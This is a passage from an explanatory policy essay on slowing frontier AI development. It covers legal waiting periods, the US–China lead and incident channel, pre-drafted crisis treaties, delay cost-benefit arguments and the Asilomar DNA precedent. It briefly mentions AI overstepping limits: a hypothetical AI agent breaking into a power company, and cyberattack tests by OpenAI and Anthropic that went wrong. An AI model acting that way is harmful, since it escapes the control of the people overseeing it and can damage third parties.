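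A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than each other. This is a strong argument for Amodei's proposed waiting periods over a private pact. Such a law would also bind a company that preferred to race.

### China and the incident channel

American law cannot make Chinese developers wait. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Carlsmith calls using such a lead for safety "burning a lead", and notes that the time gained can't exceed the lead itself. If American developers were nine months ahead and lost 75 days on every new model, while Chinese developers lost none, the lead would run out during the wait for the fourth model. In practice it would last longer, partly because some Chinese progress comes from copying American models. But a fixed wait for every model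 would eventually work only if China did something similar.

An agreement on that scale looks distant. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training. Altman's proposal, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is for a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage. The forum might suit American allies, but China would have little reason to accept certification from a body led by its main rival.

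The US and Chinese governments have agreed to two smaller measures, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ little except in what they call the technology.

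Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The channel was apparently not yet working, two months after the governments agreed to it. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

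A working channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, even though it would not commit either country to hold back a model. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and American officials could call early to explain that it was not. The channel could also help a developer in one country recognise a fault that had already appeared in the other, as OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic. For either purpose, the governments need to agree in advance what counts as an incident and who will take the calls.

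### Writing agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will end the deadlock. They think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so governments should now prepare agreements that they can adopt quickly at that point.

Nuclear safety is their clearest precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told other countries only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report any nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such reporting the year before.

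Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties with a fixed core of duties and optional parts for different kinds of crisis. Its example is an American draft to phase out certain refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries agreed to the change in 2016. Governments would set red lines in advance, such as an AI system helping to design a biological weapon, and crossing one would start agreed procedures. National emergency powers would take effect under written conditions, subject to the courts. Testing bodies like UK AISI would get a formal role in emergencies, and allied countries would form joint teams of experts.

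A weakness of relying on a crisis to prompt action is that the first one might be too large to learn from, while a smaller one may change little. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed the industry, but Trump still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often produce bad rules. Preparation is more useful for that reason, because frightened officials will probably adopt whatever draft rules they have. But drafts go out of date quickly, so someone has to rewrite them every year even though the crisis may not come.

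### How much restraint is worth

Carlsmith wants societies to build the ability to slow AI development, even if they never have to use it for long. He argues that if there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, then refusing to prepare for a slowdown amounts to planning to die in those cases. But he thinks that even if every country could agree to slow down and then start again at the right moment, it would still be unclear how long they should wait.

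The philosophical case against a long delay is that people die while they wait. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that if safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, people alive today should accept a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith explains that this holds even if the initial danger is very high, because the acceptable delay depends on how fast the danger falls.

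If safe superintelligence ended all these deaths and only living people counted, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be worth it. Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations. For them, the main risk of waiting is that some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year.

Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk by five percentage points and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. The world should then wait three years if we count only living people, or six if we count civilisation's survival. Either way, the calculation supports some delay but not waiting for proof of safety.

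Carlsmith's larger worries are practical. An international body strong enough to stop AI everywhere might concentrate power dangerously, and a democracy that slowed down alone could give the lead to an authoritarian rival. A badly run pause could turn the public against safety rules, or let untested advances pile up and arrive all at once. He still supports attempting restraint, but he would judge each form separately and keep funding safety research, which seems right because extra time achieves very little without it.

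### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have voluntarily halted promising research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease.

In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

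About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, and that a few experiments should wait. Their most inventive precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, NIH turned these ideas into binding rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them from the end of 1978, after studies found less danger than scientists had feared. In one study, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found the result far less infectious than the virus.

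The pause seems to have held among the scientists it addressed. It covered only a few experiments. The people who asked for it were among those best placed to do those experiments, so they gave up something themselves. They also knew most of their competitors. Scientists expected the pause to be short because the letter proposed a meeting to decide what came next. Public agencies paid for much of the research, and a scientist who ignored them risked losing a grant.

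In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for insulin, used bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material, and they repeated the work with DNA that NIH had certified. NIH's rules also did nothing to prevent secret work. The Soviet Union was building a hidden biological weapons programme in those years and later used genetic engineering in it.

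Some biologists came to see the episode as a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became one of its fiercest critics. But the most restrictive stage lasted only about seven months, and NIH had a procedure for loosening the rules as evidence arrived. NIH could have used the same procedure to keep the rules strict if the fears had been right.

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made this possible. Only a few companies lead the field, and many of their own staff want to slow down. But the commercial stakes are higher than in 1974, when there was hardly a biotechnology industry to lose money. Frontier AI also lacks a funder that can enforce a pause, because private investors pay for the models and want them sold. Carlsmith suggests that the small number of advanced chip suppliers could make up for this. A government that controlled access to chips would have power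 over developers much like NIH's power over laboratories, though it could abuse that power.

The 1974 scientists also asked for much less than most plans to pace AI. Developers could start with an equally narrow promise, such as not running cyberattack tests on any system that can reach the live internet until an outside body has checked the barriers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had such tests go wrong. Because the promise would delay few products, it would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint slowdown, and a company could keep it without losing customers to a rival that did not.
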